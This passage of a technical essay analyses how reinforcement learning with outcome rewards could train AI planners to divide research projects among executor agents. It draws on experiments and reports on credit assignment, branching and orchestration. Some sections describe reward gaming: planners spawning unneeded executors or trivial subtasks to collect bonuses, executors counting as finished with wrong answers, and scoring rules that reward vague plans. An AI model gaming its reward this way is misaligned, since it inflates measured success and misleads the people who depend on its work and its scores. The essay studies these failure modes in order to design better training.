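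An experiment on school mathematics supports Millidge. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model with about seven billion parameters, adjusting only 13 numbers, which fit in 26 bytes. The model's accuracy on a set of word problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on worked solutions reached 83% with the same 13 numbers, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. The whole GRPO run could have supplied at most about 90,000 bits of reward (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes), and the useful change took up 208 bits.

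The number of bits therefore doesn't limit the size of the improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the same point about choosing the best of several training runs. Picking one of eight runs conveys at most three bits, but even one bit can separate a perfect candidate from a poor one. A model that already wrote two kinds of plan equally often, one that always checks several model sizes and one that never does, would need very little information to settle on the better kind.

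But the model Morris and colleagues trained was already right three times out of four, and it may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Millidge accepts that, as this suggests, the model has to succeed sometimes before training starts, and the desired behavior has to be close to what it already does. Pass-or-fail rewards could not teach a model English from scratch, for example.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this limit for a simplified language model. If the model already produces the correct answer with probability α, the number of scored attempts it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If it does no better than random guessing, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. Suppose a plan consists of ten decisions with four options each, and only one combination works. A planner that guesses at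 random and learns only the final result needs about a million attempts on average to succeed once. With reliable feedback after each decision, it needs at most 40. The proofs assume exactly one correct answer to each prompt, but a research project usually has many workable splits, so a planner's odds should be better than in this example. Even so, a planner that has never seen a certain kind of project split well may be close to random guessing.

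### What models have read about splitting projects

Whether Millidge's reply applies to research planning therefore depends on what models learned about planning before reinforcement learning began. They were trained on millions of papers, but papers mostly report the experiments that teams kept. A paper on data mixes will give the sizes of its small runs, but it will rarely mention the plan that the team gave up in the second week, or why they thought a pilot was worth running.

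Records that connect how a project was split into tasks with later revisions to that split and the project's outcome must be a tiny share of what models read. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, they are certain that no frontier model has trained on data about the process that produced the original figures, because it was "simply never recorded". That may be too strong as a general statement, since grant proposals contain plans with budgets, open-source projects keep public task lists, and the Olmo developers reported how often they revised their datasets. But a proposal is written before the results, and a task list seldom explains why its author chose those tasks.

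Epoch AI found that models propose promising research directions but struggle to turn them into workable experiments. We would expect this if the training text contains many research questions and results but few plans. The finding is weak evidence for that explanation, since models could also struggle because nobody has trained them to do this.

A lab could pay experts to fill the gap. Labs already do much of this, according to Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*. For each skill, at least hundreds of experts write example solutions and rubrics, and GRPO then generates hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task. Patel notes that people take in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models wouldn't eliminate this difference, since Patel calculates from published scaling laws that even an infinitely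 large model would need only about ten times less data for the same prediction error.

Patel thinks this inefficiency is acceptable for common office work, because a lab can train a skill once and use it in billions of sessions. Research planning could also justify a large expense, since a lab would use the skill in all its projects. But the lab would have to hire the scarce experts who split projects well, and they learned in a way that GRPO doesn't copy. Someone who leads a few dozen projects in a career gets only a few dozen final results. They learn mostly from what happens along the way, such as working out why a pilot gave a strange number.

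### How long the training would take

However informative a project's result is, the model can't learn from it until the project ends. After each update, the model has to attempt new projects so that the next update reflects how it now plans. Faraday's training took 659 updates, the first 382 with a limit of half an hour per rollout and the rest with a limit of one hour. If each update had required waiting for a rollout that used its full time limit, the total wait would have been 468 hours, or 19.5 days. With projects that take a month each, the same 659 updates would take about 55 years.

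| Updates | One-hour projects | One-day projects | One-week projects | One-month projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 659 | 27 days | 1.8 years | 13 years | 55 years |
| 100 | 4 days | 100 days | 1.9 years | 8.3 years |
| 10 | 10 hours | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |

These figures are elapsed times, which may be shorter than a person would need. An AI agent writes code much faster than people do, but it can't speed up a training run on a fixed set of chips. If a person's 30-day project includes 20 days of waiting for experiments, an agent that does everything else ten times faster still needs 21 days.

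Updates can also overlap. Falck and colleagues let rollouts run while training continued, so the model could learn from attempts by a version of itself three to six updates old. With month-long projects, that would cut the 55 years to between 9 and 18. Allowing older rollouts would save more time, but language models train poorly on them. In one comparison run, the gap between the model generating the rollouts and the model being trained grew just before training collapsed. Falck and colleagues call a growing gap a common warning sign.

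Running more projects in parallel makes each update more informative, but it doesn't shorten the wait for each update. At p = 0.02, a group of 64 rollouts has no successes 27% of the time, compared with 85% for a group of eight. Faraday's training used 80 rollouts per update and about 53,000 in total. If each rollout took a month, that would be 4,400 years of project time. Barnett and colleagues expect labs to pay for tasks amounting to 10,000 years of human work, so the total is not unreasonable by their standards, but every project would also need computing power for its own experiments.

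**Making fewer updates** is more promising, since Millidge observed gains within ten updates. Ten updates with 5,300 month-long projects each would use as many rollouts as Faraday's training and finish in ten months. But the model would get only ten chances to try out what it had learned. GRPO also limits the size of each update, so a bigger batch would make the direction more accurate without making the step proportionally longer.

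More detailed feedback could also reduce the number of updates. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports that adding written critiques of earlier failures let a model converge in less than half as many steps as with scores alone. Halving 55 years still leaves about 27, so critiques would need to be combined with other savings.

Developers use shorter projects as stand-ins. Falck and colleagues kept their tasks short partly so they could run enough rollouts, and partly because they believe that testing small versions of ideas quickly is a skill that transfers. In a small check, they gave Faraday and Claude Opus 4.8 eight replication tasks with limits of up to eight hours, and Faraday scored higher on five. If the two models were equally good, Faraday would do at least that well by chance about a third of the time. The researchers also hadn't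 validated their grader on work of that size, and a month-long project would be 90 times as long as even the eight-hour limit.

Short projects may teach the wrong habits. In a data-mix project that has to finish in an hour, the "full" run is tiny, so testing at a single small size will usually work, and testing at several sizes will look like a waste of the budget. A planner trained on thousands of such projects would learn to skip testing at several sizes, which is the check that matters most at full scale. Short projects can also be too easy. When the probability of success p is 0.95, a rollout carries at most 0.29 bits, because success is now as predictable as failure was at the start.

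### Learning from projects that have already finished

Logs of past projects already include the results, so training on them involves no wait. But they suit GRPO badly, because GRPO compares several attempts at the same project, and a lab normally carries out a project once, with one split into tasks. A log of a successful data-mix study doesn't show whether a plan that used fewer resources would have worked as well.

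Logs contain far more than a final score. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) shows how a model might use that extra material. In one case, all eight rollouts of a problem failed, so GRPO provided no learning signal. Four used up their whole budget of 8,192 tokens without running any code, and a fifth ran out after one failed attempt to run some. The other three ran code until they reached the turn limit, then settled on a flawed method. The researchers show a teacher model what went wrong, and the model in training learns from the teacher. At least five of these failures involved running out of budget, which is the kind of mistake a planner needs to learn from. But the rollouts were the model's own recent attempts at a short problem, which are very different from a human team's records of a six-month project.

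A simpler use of logs is to train the model to imitate the good plans in them before reinforcement learning begins. By Patel's formula, when the model rarely succeeds (low p), it learns the most from demonstrations and the least from rewards. Millidge also expects developers to need extra training on examples of the desired behavior until the model succeeds often enough for rewards to work. The old logs may not exist, but a lab whose agents now do much of its research can keep complete transcripts from now on, including the abandoned plans that papers leave out.

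However, too much imitation before reinforcement learning can make the result worse. Aphale and Liu trained versions of a three-billion-parameter coding model on worked solutions, for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data, and then applied GRPO. Before GRPO, the longest-trained version was the best, solving 18.7% of problems per attempt against 15.1% for the shortest-trained. But its solutions had become so alike that its attempts tended to fail together, and after 200 GRPO updates it solved only 2%. Its chance of solving a problem within ten attempts peaked at 48%, compared with 81% for the shortest-trained version. A larger model that began at 35% or more did not collapse this way. A lab that trains a planner on its own logs would need to stop the imitation training while the planner still proposes several different ways to split a project, because GRPO learns by comparing different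 attempts.

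## Telling a bad plan from bad execution and bad luck

The reward from a research project depends on the plan, the executor's skill and chance. These causes are confounded, meaning that the learner receives only their combined result, which isn't enough to identify which of them was responsible.

Suppose the planner makes two attempts at the data-mix project. In the first, it chooses the sound split, but a bug in the executor's code loads one source twice, so the formula is fitted to corrupted numbers and the new mix saves nothing. In the second, the plan includes tests at only one small size. The ranking of the mixes looks unstable, so the executor, a strong coding model, adds two larger sizes that the plan left out, and the project saves 12%. GRPO then makes the poor plan more likely and the sound one less likely. If this happens often, the planner learns to leave out the larger sizes,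 and it will still do so when paired with an executor that follows instructions literally.

### How much of the reward the plan explains

A standard identity splits the variance of the reward R into two parts:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | plan]) + E[Var(R | plan)]

E[R | plan] is the average reward a plan would earn over many executions. Var(E[R | plan]) measures how much these averages differ between plans, and E[Var(R | plan)] measures how much a single plan's reward varies between executions, on average.

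Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, average reward has a standard deviation of 0.1 across plans, and reward has a standard deviation of 0.4 across executions of the same plan. The variances are 0.01 and 0.16, which add up to 0.17, so the plan explains 0.01 / 0.17, or about 6%, of the variance in reward. These numbers are invented, but they aren't especially pessimistic. In the earlier example, where sound plans reached the target 60% of the time and poor ones 40%, the plan explains only 4%.

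Running each plan m times and averaging the results reduces the execution variance to 0.16 / m.

| Executions per plan | Variance explained by the plan | Chance that the better of two plans scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 57% |
| 4 | 20% | 64% |
| 16 | 50% | 76% |
| 64 | 80% | 92% |

The last column compares two plans whose true averages differ by 0.1, assuming normally distributed results. Even with sixteen executions, the worse plan still has the higher average result about a quarter of the time.

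A lab can also average out luck without repeating any plan. Suppose it has 64 rollouts and wants to know whether testing at several sizes improves results. It could run four plans 16 times each or 64 plans once each, with half the plans including the extra sizes. With the same standard deviations as before, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.14 with four plans and 0.10 with 64. Both options average out execution luck equally well, but using 64 plans also averages out more of the other differences between plans. So a 6% share makes learning slow but not impossible, and ordinary GRPO can pick up general habits this way. Repeating a plan is more useful when the lab needs to know whether that particular plan is good, or wants to train planning and execution on separate signals.

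Some of the randomness in a project's score comes from the grader, and this part is easy to reduce because the lab can grade a finished project again without rerunning it. Falck and colleagues averaged three gradings of each of Faraday's rollouts. Each grading took at most ten minutes, while a rollout took up to an hour.

### Freezing the executor

Averaging works if execution errors are unrelated to the choice of plan, but joint training can make them depend on it. When the planner and executor learn together, the executor gets the most practice with the kinds of plan the planner already prefers. An unfamiliar plan then scores badly because the executor has never tried one like it, and the planner may abandon it before the executor learns to carry it out.

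Freezing the executor (leaving its parameters unchanged) while the planner trains prevents this. Moonshot AI did this when it trained Kimi K2.5 to delegate. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training for teams of models, describes a method called Puppeteer that also freezes the executor.

Freezing the executor works only if it is already good enough for sound plans to succeed fairly often. It also prevents execution from improving during training. Much of the randomness in the results remains, because a frozen model still makes different choices and mistakes each time it runs.

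### Running each plan several times

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built repetition into GRPO in *StraTA*. They trained small language models on household chores in a text simulation, online shopping and simulated science experiments. For each task, the model writes four short strategies and attempts the task eight times under each one. GRPO trains planning by comparing the strategies with each other. It trains execution separately by comparing the eight attempts under each strategy, so an attempt gets no credit for having started from a good strategy.

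A strategy's score is the average of the best four of its eight attempts, because the worst attempts may reflect slips in execution. With a three-billion-parameter model, this rule led to 88.6% success on the household tasks, compared with 85.0% when all eight attempts counted and 71.0% when only the top tenth did, which here means the single best attempt.

Ignoring a plan's worst attempts is riskier in research, where a vague specification can cause the executor's mistakes. Suppose one plan specifies the learning rate for the pilot runs and scores 0.8 every time. Another omits it, so half the executions use a suitable rate and score 1, and the other half score 0. The vague plan averages only 0.5, but counting just the best half of each plan's attempts would give it 1 and the specific plan 0.8. This would train the planner to write vague specifications.

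Xue and colleagues also found that a model tends to write nearly identical strategies for the same task, even when its sampling is made more random. They therefore generated 32 candidates and kept the four that differed most. In the version without other additions, this raised success on the household tasks from 79.0% to 87.9%. The variance formula suggests why this might help. If more varied plans doubled the standard deviation of the plans' averages from 0.1 to 0.2, the plan would explain 20% of the variance with one run per plan, the same share as running each of the original plans four times. Writing extra plans takes almost no compute compared with carrying them out, but selecting for variety may also bring in more bad plans.

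The full method reached 93.1% on the household tasks with a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 79.3% for ordinary GRPO given the same 32 attempts per task. The GRPO model wrote no strategy, so the difference combines the benefit of having a plan with any benefit of better credit assignment. Training took 150 updates of 16 tasks each, or 76,800 attempts of at most 50 steps. That is more attempts than Faraday's training used, and a lab couldn't run nearly as many long research projects. The strategy also stays fixed throughout each attempt, so the model gets no practice in revising a plan.

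### Branching at planning decisions

Revisions are harder to evaluate than opening plans. If a planner assigns a second executor to a project in its third week and the project succeeds, it might have succeeded without the change. Zhang points out that completed rollouts can't show whether the change helped unless they include both choices made from the same point, or the researchers add further assumptions. A GRPO group can include different opening plans made from the same point, since all its rollouts start from the same prompt. By the third week, each rollout has its own history, so the planners no longer face quite the same decision.

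The lab can compare plans by branching, which means saving the state of the project at a planning decision, then continuing from there several times with each choice. E3-Orch, a method for training orchestrators, uses this kind of branching.

The amount of extra work depends on when the decisions occur. If a project has planning decisions at the start and at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, running one extra continuation from each takes as much work as 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3 more projects. Later branches take less work and are less noisy, because both choices share everything before the branch. If luck accumulates evenly over the project, the last fifth contributes a variance of 0.032, which is a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.4 for the whole project.

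Branching requires the lab to restore the saved state. That is easy for files and model checkpoints, but a human executor will remember the first attempt. The number of branches also has to stay small. Zhang notes that the work of testing alternatives to individual messages grows at least in proportion to the number of messages times the number of alternatives, and Kimi K2.5's rollouts reach 1,500 steps. A lab would have to choose a few planning decisions to test in advance, and it may leave out the one that most affected the result.

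### Estimating how the project will end

Predicting how a project will end takes less compute than continuing it several times. A value model estimates the final reward from the work so far, and each step can be credited with the change in that estimate. A sound plan raises the estimate as soon as the planner writes it. If a bug appears later, the estimate drops at that step, so the drop counts against that step and not the plan.

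This works only if the value model predicts well. It has to learn from the same confounded results as the planner, but it can pool results from many similar plans. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from models that answer questions with a search engine. It compares GRPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that, unlike GRPO, trains a value model. In this setup, PPO used the value model as a baseline for the final reward, not to score each step. A seven-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 37.3% of the time after PPO and 28.5% after GRPO. At three billion parameters, the two were about equal, at 30.2% and 30.9%. A value model is therefore not reliably better even on short tasks, and there would be far fewer finished research projects to train it on.

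Xie and colleagues then added a reward for each search that needs no separately trained value model. A frozen copy of the model being trained measures how probable the correct answer is before and after the search. The reward for search k is

Δₖ = α[Φ(Sₖ) − Φ(Sₖ₋₁)]

where Φ is the logarithm of that probability, Sₖ is the text up to and including search k, and α sets the size of the reward. Because each reward is a difference, the intermediate values of Φ cancel when the rewards are added up, and the agent can't earn more by dividing one useful search into several small ones. In a comparison of reward designs, this one raised PPO's accuracy from 37.3% to 40.9%.

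The method needs a known correct answer. A project that replicates a published result has something close to one, but the data-mix project doesn't. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a more direct way to divide credit in a team of models. After each search, the answer-writing model writes a trial answer from the evidence gathered so far, and the search is rewarded for the change in the answer's score. Writing a trial answer takes little compute, but the equivalent in research would be to finish the project from that point, which takes as much compute as branching.

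### A judge that assigns credit turn by turn

A language model can also read the record of a finished project and judge which turns helped. This needs no extra executions, but it assumes the judge can recognize a good planning decision and won't blame the plan just because the record shows the project failed.

How the judge's assessment is used in the reward also matters. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes a version in which each turn's reward is the judge's weight for that turn times the final reward. If a bug ruins the project and the final reward is 0, every turn gets 0, so even a perfect judge couldn't give a sound plan any credit. Faraday's judge avoids this by weighting each turn's advantage instead. The advantage is negative for a below-average project, so the judge can put most of the blame on the turn with the bug.

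The evidence on such judges is mixed. Xie and colleagues tried one that scored each search against a rubric, and GRPO's accuracy was 28.2% with it and 28.5% without it. They suggest that the scores were noisy, perhaps because the judge matched surface wording. Falck and colleagues cite this as a negative result for an idea similar to theirs, although Faraday's training collapsed when they removed the judge's weights. The two findings are compatible, since Xie and colleagues' question-answering agent made at most four searches, which leaves little credit to redistribute, while Faraday's rollouts lasted up to an hour. The judges also differed in what they could inspect and in how their scores affected training.

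Poor turn-by-turn rewards can be worse than none. When Xie and colleagues gave PPO simple rule-based rewards for each search, its accuracy fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Xue and colleagues limited this risk by keeping the penalties small. Their model reviews its own attempts and flags steps that neither followed the strategy nor made progress, and each flag carries a penalty of 0.1. When they raised the penalty to 1, success on the shopping tasks fell from 73.4% to 61.8%. The model's judgments matched those of GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, 72.6% of the time before training and 90.1% after 50 updates.

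Combining these remedies can reward the same success twice, once when a value model credits the planner for delegating a task and again when a judge credits the message that the executor sent back. Zhang found no method that divides the reward exactly between such channels.

### A plan that suits only one executor

Even if a lab removed all the noise and learned exactly how well each plan works with its current executor, the best plan might still be wrong for the next executor. How finely to split a project depends on how often the executor makes mistakes.

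Consider again a project of 690 steps, in which one slip ruins the piece of work that contains it. The planner cuts the project into k equal pieces, each ending in a reliable test that costs as much as 30 steps. If the executor gets each step right with probability q, the expected cost in steps is

k × (690/k + 30) / q^(690/k)

| | Executor at 99% per step | Executor at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
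| 16 pieces | 1,805 steps | 1,222 steps |
| 4 pieces | 4,586 steps | 963 steps |

Sixteen pieces is about the best choice for the weaker executor, and four is best for the stronger one. Repeating the plans with either executor would only make the lab more confident about the best number of pieces for that executor.

Upgrading the executor after training the planner is safer than downgrading it. A planner that learned to use 16 pieces with the worse executor would spend 27% more than necessary with the better one, while a planner that learned to use four pieces with the better executor would spend 2.5 times as much as necessary with the worse one.

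This fits a result from Falck and colleagues, who took a version of Faraday trained only with GPT-5.4 mini as its coding agent and swapped in the stronger GPT-5.5. Faraday's average score on unfamiliar tasks rose without retraining. This is good evidence that its skill wasn't tied to one executor. But in the example, the 16-piece plan also takes fewer resources with the better executor, even though it is no longer the best plan. To find out how much a planner loses by learning with a different executor, researchers would need to compare it with one trained for equally long with GPT-5.5 from the start.

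Training with a range of executors, and telling the planner which one will carry out its plan, should reduce the dependence on any one executor. It would also spread the same number of rollouts across more combinations of plan and executor, leaving fewer repeats of each.

### A ranking that reverses at a larger scale

A planner trained on small projects may learn to skip tests at several sizes, as the earlier example of hour-long projects suggested. Suppose tests at several sizes use 4 units of computation and always find a mix that reduces the full run's computation by 10%. Tests at a single size use 1 unit and find such a mix 80% of the time, saving nothing otherwise. When the full run takes 20 units, the single-size plan saves a net 0.6 units on average, while the more careful plan uses 2 units more than it saves. When the full run takes 1,000 units, the single-size plan saves a net 79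 units on average and the careful plan saves 96. The careful plan is better only when the full run takes more than 150 units. If all the training projects are smaller than that, more executions will only strengthen the planner's habit of skipping tests at several sizes.

How serious this is depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. For data mixes, several findings are encouraging. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that the ranking of mixes hardly changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, as long as the test text stayed the same. *MergeMix* (2026) found that a mix chosen with an eight-billion-parameter model beat a manually tuned mix at 16 billion. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), changes to the training data had similar effects on models up to 175 times smaller than the reference model, but models about 370 times smaller tended to predict its behavior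 poorly.

The limits also depend on what the lab measures. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) found that 70-million-parameter models ranked mixes well by performance on one source of web text, but much less accurately by several combined measures, which are closer to what a lab wants from a new model. Wang and colleagues cite another reason for caution, a proof that the best ratio of factual text to web text can shift significantly as models grow.

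These studies compare data mixes, and rankings of plans may not carry over to larger scales as well. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of mixes on small models matched the ranking on large ones, and a lab could do the same for plans by carrying out a dozen of them at both scales. But noise in execution affects this test too. If plans explain 6% of the variance at the larger scale and each plan gets one large execution, the expected correlation is only about 0.24, even if the true rankings agree perfectly and the lab knows the small-scale averages exactly. With 16 large executions of each plan, it would be about 0.71, but the lab would have to pay for 192 large projects.

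## What models learn when trained to divide tasks among sub-agents

A lab can run a plan dozens of times when each attempt takes minutes. Several teams have therefore trained planners on web searches, coding problems and office work. These experiments are the most direct tests so far of whether an outcome reward can teach a model to divide up work.

### How Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 to delegate

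Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a training method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The planner has the usual tools for searching, browsing and running code, plus one that creates an executor with a name and written instructions and another that assigns it a task. Several executors can work at once. Each keeps its own record of the work and sends the planner a single message when it finishes.

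The executors are copies of the model from an earlier stage of training. Moonshot keeps them frozen while it trains the planner, and treats their messages as outside information, like a web page. It began with small executors to save computation and later switched to larger ones.

The planner's reward is a weighted sum:

reward = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf is the outcome reward, r_parallel is a bonus for creating executors, and r_finish is a bonus for the share of subtasks that the executors complete. Moonshot gradually lowers the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training.

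The r_parallel bonus is meant to prevent what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the planner does everything itself, one step after another. A planner that is new to delegating probably does it badly, so working alone will often score higher at first. If the planner then stops delegating, no rollout in the group shows how well delegating could work. The bonus keeps the planner delegating until it is good enough at it to benefit.

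But a bonus for creating executors can lead to the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the planner creates many executors without dividing the task usefully. The r_finish term discourages this, since executors with impossible assignments won't complete them. The check is weak, though, because a planner can also raise the completion rate by assigning trivial subtasks. Zhang reads the term as rewarding executors for finishing at all, which they could do with a wrong answer.

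Phasing out both bonuses limits the harm they do. Suppose λ₁ is 0.2 and two rollouts reach the right answer, one without executors and one with ten that it didn't need. The second rollout scores up to 0.2 more, so the planner learns to use executors it doesn't need. Once λ₁ is zero, the two rollouts score the same.

### Counting critical steps

Moonshot limits the length of a rollout by its critical steps, which measure how long the task takes when executors work side by side. It divides the rollout into stages. In each stage, the planner either uses a tool itself or sends out a group of executors and waits for all of them:

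critical steps = Σₜ (planner's steps in stage t + steps of the slowest executor in stage t)

Suppose a task involves reading 12 documents, and each takes five steps to read. The planner also needs one step to list the documents, one to write the answer and, if it delegates, one to send out the executors.

| How the planner divides the reading | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| No executors | 62 | 62 |
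| Four executors, three documents each | 1 + (1 + 15) + 1 = 18 | 63 |
| Four executors, with nine, one, one and one | 1 + (1 + 45) + 1 = 48 | 63 |
| Eight executors, two for each set of three documents | 18 | 123 |

An uneven split loses most of the benefit, so a limit on critical steps pushes the planner to balance the work. Duplicate executors don't help the planner, but they don't use up any of the limit either, even though they double the reading. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains the planner and the executors together, uses a similar count and warns that redundant executors can inflate the measured speed-up. It therefore reports speed-up alongside answer quality and total tokens.

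Critical steps would be a poor measure of the time and compute a research project uses, because a tool call that starts a training run counts as one step no matter how long the run takes or how many chips it uses.

Moonshot also chose training tasks that favor delegation. Some require searching many independent sources, and others involve long documents or large batches of downloads. A single agent would struggle to finish them within the step limits. The prompts never tell the planner to work in parallel, so it has to learn to do so by trial and error.

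### How much Kimi K2.5 gained

During training, the planner's accuracy and its use of parallel executors rose steadily. Moonshot then compared the trained planner and its executors with Kimi K2.5 working alone.

| Test | Alone | With executors |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from the web) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own test (large search, download, reading and writing jobs) | 41.6% | 58.3% |

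On WideSearch, the planner with executors reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and the speedup was larger at higher levels of quality. According to the announcement on the Kimi website, total running time fell by 80% in internal tests.

The speed-up is good evidence that the planner divides these tasks sensibly, since badly balanced or dependent pieces wouldn't have saved much time. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. On BrowseComp, a single Kimi agent that cleared its history whenever it got too long scored 74.9%. Most of the 17.8-point gain could therefore come from keeping each model's working text short, which executors also do, rather than from dividing the task well. The executors also had much more room to work, with up to 100 steps each on top of the planner's 15.

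Moonshot's comparison also leaves out an untrained planner with the same tools, so the effect of the training can't be separated from the effect of having executors. Executors can help a lot even without training. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as both planner and executor, with no extra training. This system scored 80.0% on GAIA, a test of questions that require web searches and file handling, compared with 49.1% for the same model in a simple single-agent loop and 66.1% for the best other system tested. Zhang adds that Moonshot disclosed too little about its data, optimizer and ablations for others to reproduce its method.

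### Milestones and branches in E3-Orch

Smaller-scale academic work fills some of these gaps. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter planner on about 7,000 tasks in mathematics, science, web research, online shopping and simulated household chores. As in Kimi's training, the executors stayed frozen.

The planner works in rounds, so it never has to commit to a complete plan at the start. It proposes a milestone, an intermediate goal that the instructions require to be independently verifiable. It then writes a plan for that milestone alone, as a dependency graph that lists the subtasks, assigns each to an executor and records which ones need the results of others. To compare the sizes of two museums' collections, for example, two executors could look up the numbers at the same time, and a third subtask would compare them once both were found. The system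 runs the plan and summarizes the results, and the planner then proposes another milestone or finishes.

During training, the system runs several complete rollouts of a task and then branches from randomly chosen decisions. A branch at a milestone replaces the milestone and its plan, while a branch at a plan replaces only the plan. Each decision then gets a performance reward, a cost reward and a completeness reward.

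If k of the n rollouts that followed a decision succeeded, the performance reward is the estimated probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n attempts. This takes account of the amount of evidence. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, two in four earn 0.92, and no successes always earn 0.5. However, the reward hardly distinguishes good decisions from very good ones. Four successes in five attempts earn 0.992, and five in five earn 0.999. In the earlier example, testing at a single size worked 80% of the time, and this reward would barely separate it from testing at several sizes whenever the comparison also included plans that failed completely.

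The cost reward compares the executor cost after a decision with the cost after alternative decisions from the same starting point. The completeness reward is 1 if a decision has the right format and the system can execute it, and 0 otherwise. For a plan, the dependencies must contain no loops, every subtask must have an available executor, and the plan must produce a result. Despite its name, this reward doesn't check whether the subtasks cover everything the milestone needs, so a data-mix plan that skipped the contamination check could still receive a reward of 1.

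Liu and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. The scores below are average percentages for each type of task.

| Version | Mathematics | Household and shopping | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |
| Independent rollouts instead of branches | 48.8 | 62.3 | 10.0 |
| Plain success rate as the performance reward | 50.1 | 63.2 | 12.5 |
| No cost reward | 50.6 | 65.1 | 13.5 |

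Branching had the largest effect. It added about four points on each type of task, which raised the deep research score by two-fifths. This supports comparing decisions from a shared starting point, at least when restarting there takes few resources. Removing the cost reward had a small effect on accuracy but made the executors write 24% to 82% more tokens.

The full method beat the best of 11 competing systems on all seven benchmarks, by between 0.7 and 3.8 points. It stayed ahead when the researchers replaced the executors with the stronger GPT-5 mini without changing the planner. The planner also learned to budget its use of the executors differently for different tasks. In the published configuration, both executors were the same model, but one could read twice as much text and was listed in the planner's instructions as stronger and more expensive. During training, the cheaper executor's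 share of subtasks rose from 62% to 77% on GAIA and fell from 55% to 32% on household chores, where a long record of past actions is useful.

### Imitating good planners first

Planners can also improve through imitation, without reinforcement learning. Ruan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate 2,000 recorded rollouts in which Gemini 3 Flash was the planner. The trained planner's score on GAIA rose from 57.0% to 68.5% with Gemini 3 Flash as executor. They conclude that orchestration is a learnable skill. But the planner also made 56% more attempts after training, and the average cost of a task rose from $0.36 to $0.68. Some of the gain may therefore come from making more attempts rather than from dividing tasks better.

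In another of their experiments, on 50 GAIA tasks, executors succeeded 86% of the time when they received only an instruction, 84% when they received the planner's whole history, and 96% when the planner selected what they needed to know. The last approach led the other two by only five or six tasks, but this fits the idea that writing a good specification includes deciding what to leave out.

*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and measured it after each stage. The planner can answer a question directly or split it into pieces, and it assigns each piece to one of nine commercial models. It first imitated about 61,000 successful rollouts by a stronger planner. It then trained with GRPO on 2,976 questions that both the stronger planner and an early version of the trained planner had got wrong.

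| Stage | Average over 13 benchmarks | Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| After imitation | 61.3% | 56.0% |
| After GRPO | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| GRPO with branching | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| Branching plus credit for each turn | 77.0% | 81.8% |

Outcome rewards added as much as imitation did, even though the planner's teacher had failed to answer the training questions correctly. Finer credit assignment added only 2.5 points on average, perhaps because these rollouts have at most eight turns and so contain few decisions to assign credit to.

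It is less clear that the planner learned to split tasks better. Each problem in HumanEval, one of the 13 benchmarks, requires only a single short function, so there is almost nothing to split. Yet the score rose from 65% to 79% with imitation and to 92% with GRPO. On such problems the planner must have learned mainly which model to use. Cui and colleagues attribute the later gains to choosing the right executor, not to using more executors.

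They also had to stop the planner from choosing executors by name, so during training they gave it only numbered labels, which changed from one rollout to the next. When they showed it the models' names, accuracy rose by less than one point on each type of task, but the cost per question rose from $0.16 to $0.82. With the names, the planner seems to send famous models work that cheaper ones could do.

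Their safeguard against planners that optimize for bonuses differs from Moonshot's. A wrong answer can earn at most 0.1 for a well-formed plan, while a correct answer earns at least 0.9 even if it took a lot of resources. Such a cap would be harder to set for research projects, because their outcomes are rarely simply correct.

### How well models orchestrate in an unfamiliar system

All these results come from testing planners in the same systems where the developers trained or tuned them. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as planners in one common system, with 50 examples of each of eight tasks. The planner can't use tools or answer by itself, and it doesn't see all the task's material. It has to create executors, choose a model for each from a shared pool and combine their results.

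GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, at 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 43.5. Newer models would probably do better. Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8, below three other open models that scored about 40, although Moonshot had trained it specifically for this role. It ran the most executors at once on average, but Gemini 3 Flash, which ran a moderate number, saved the most time by working in parallel.

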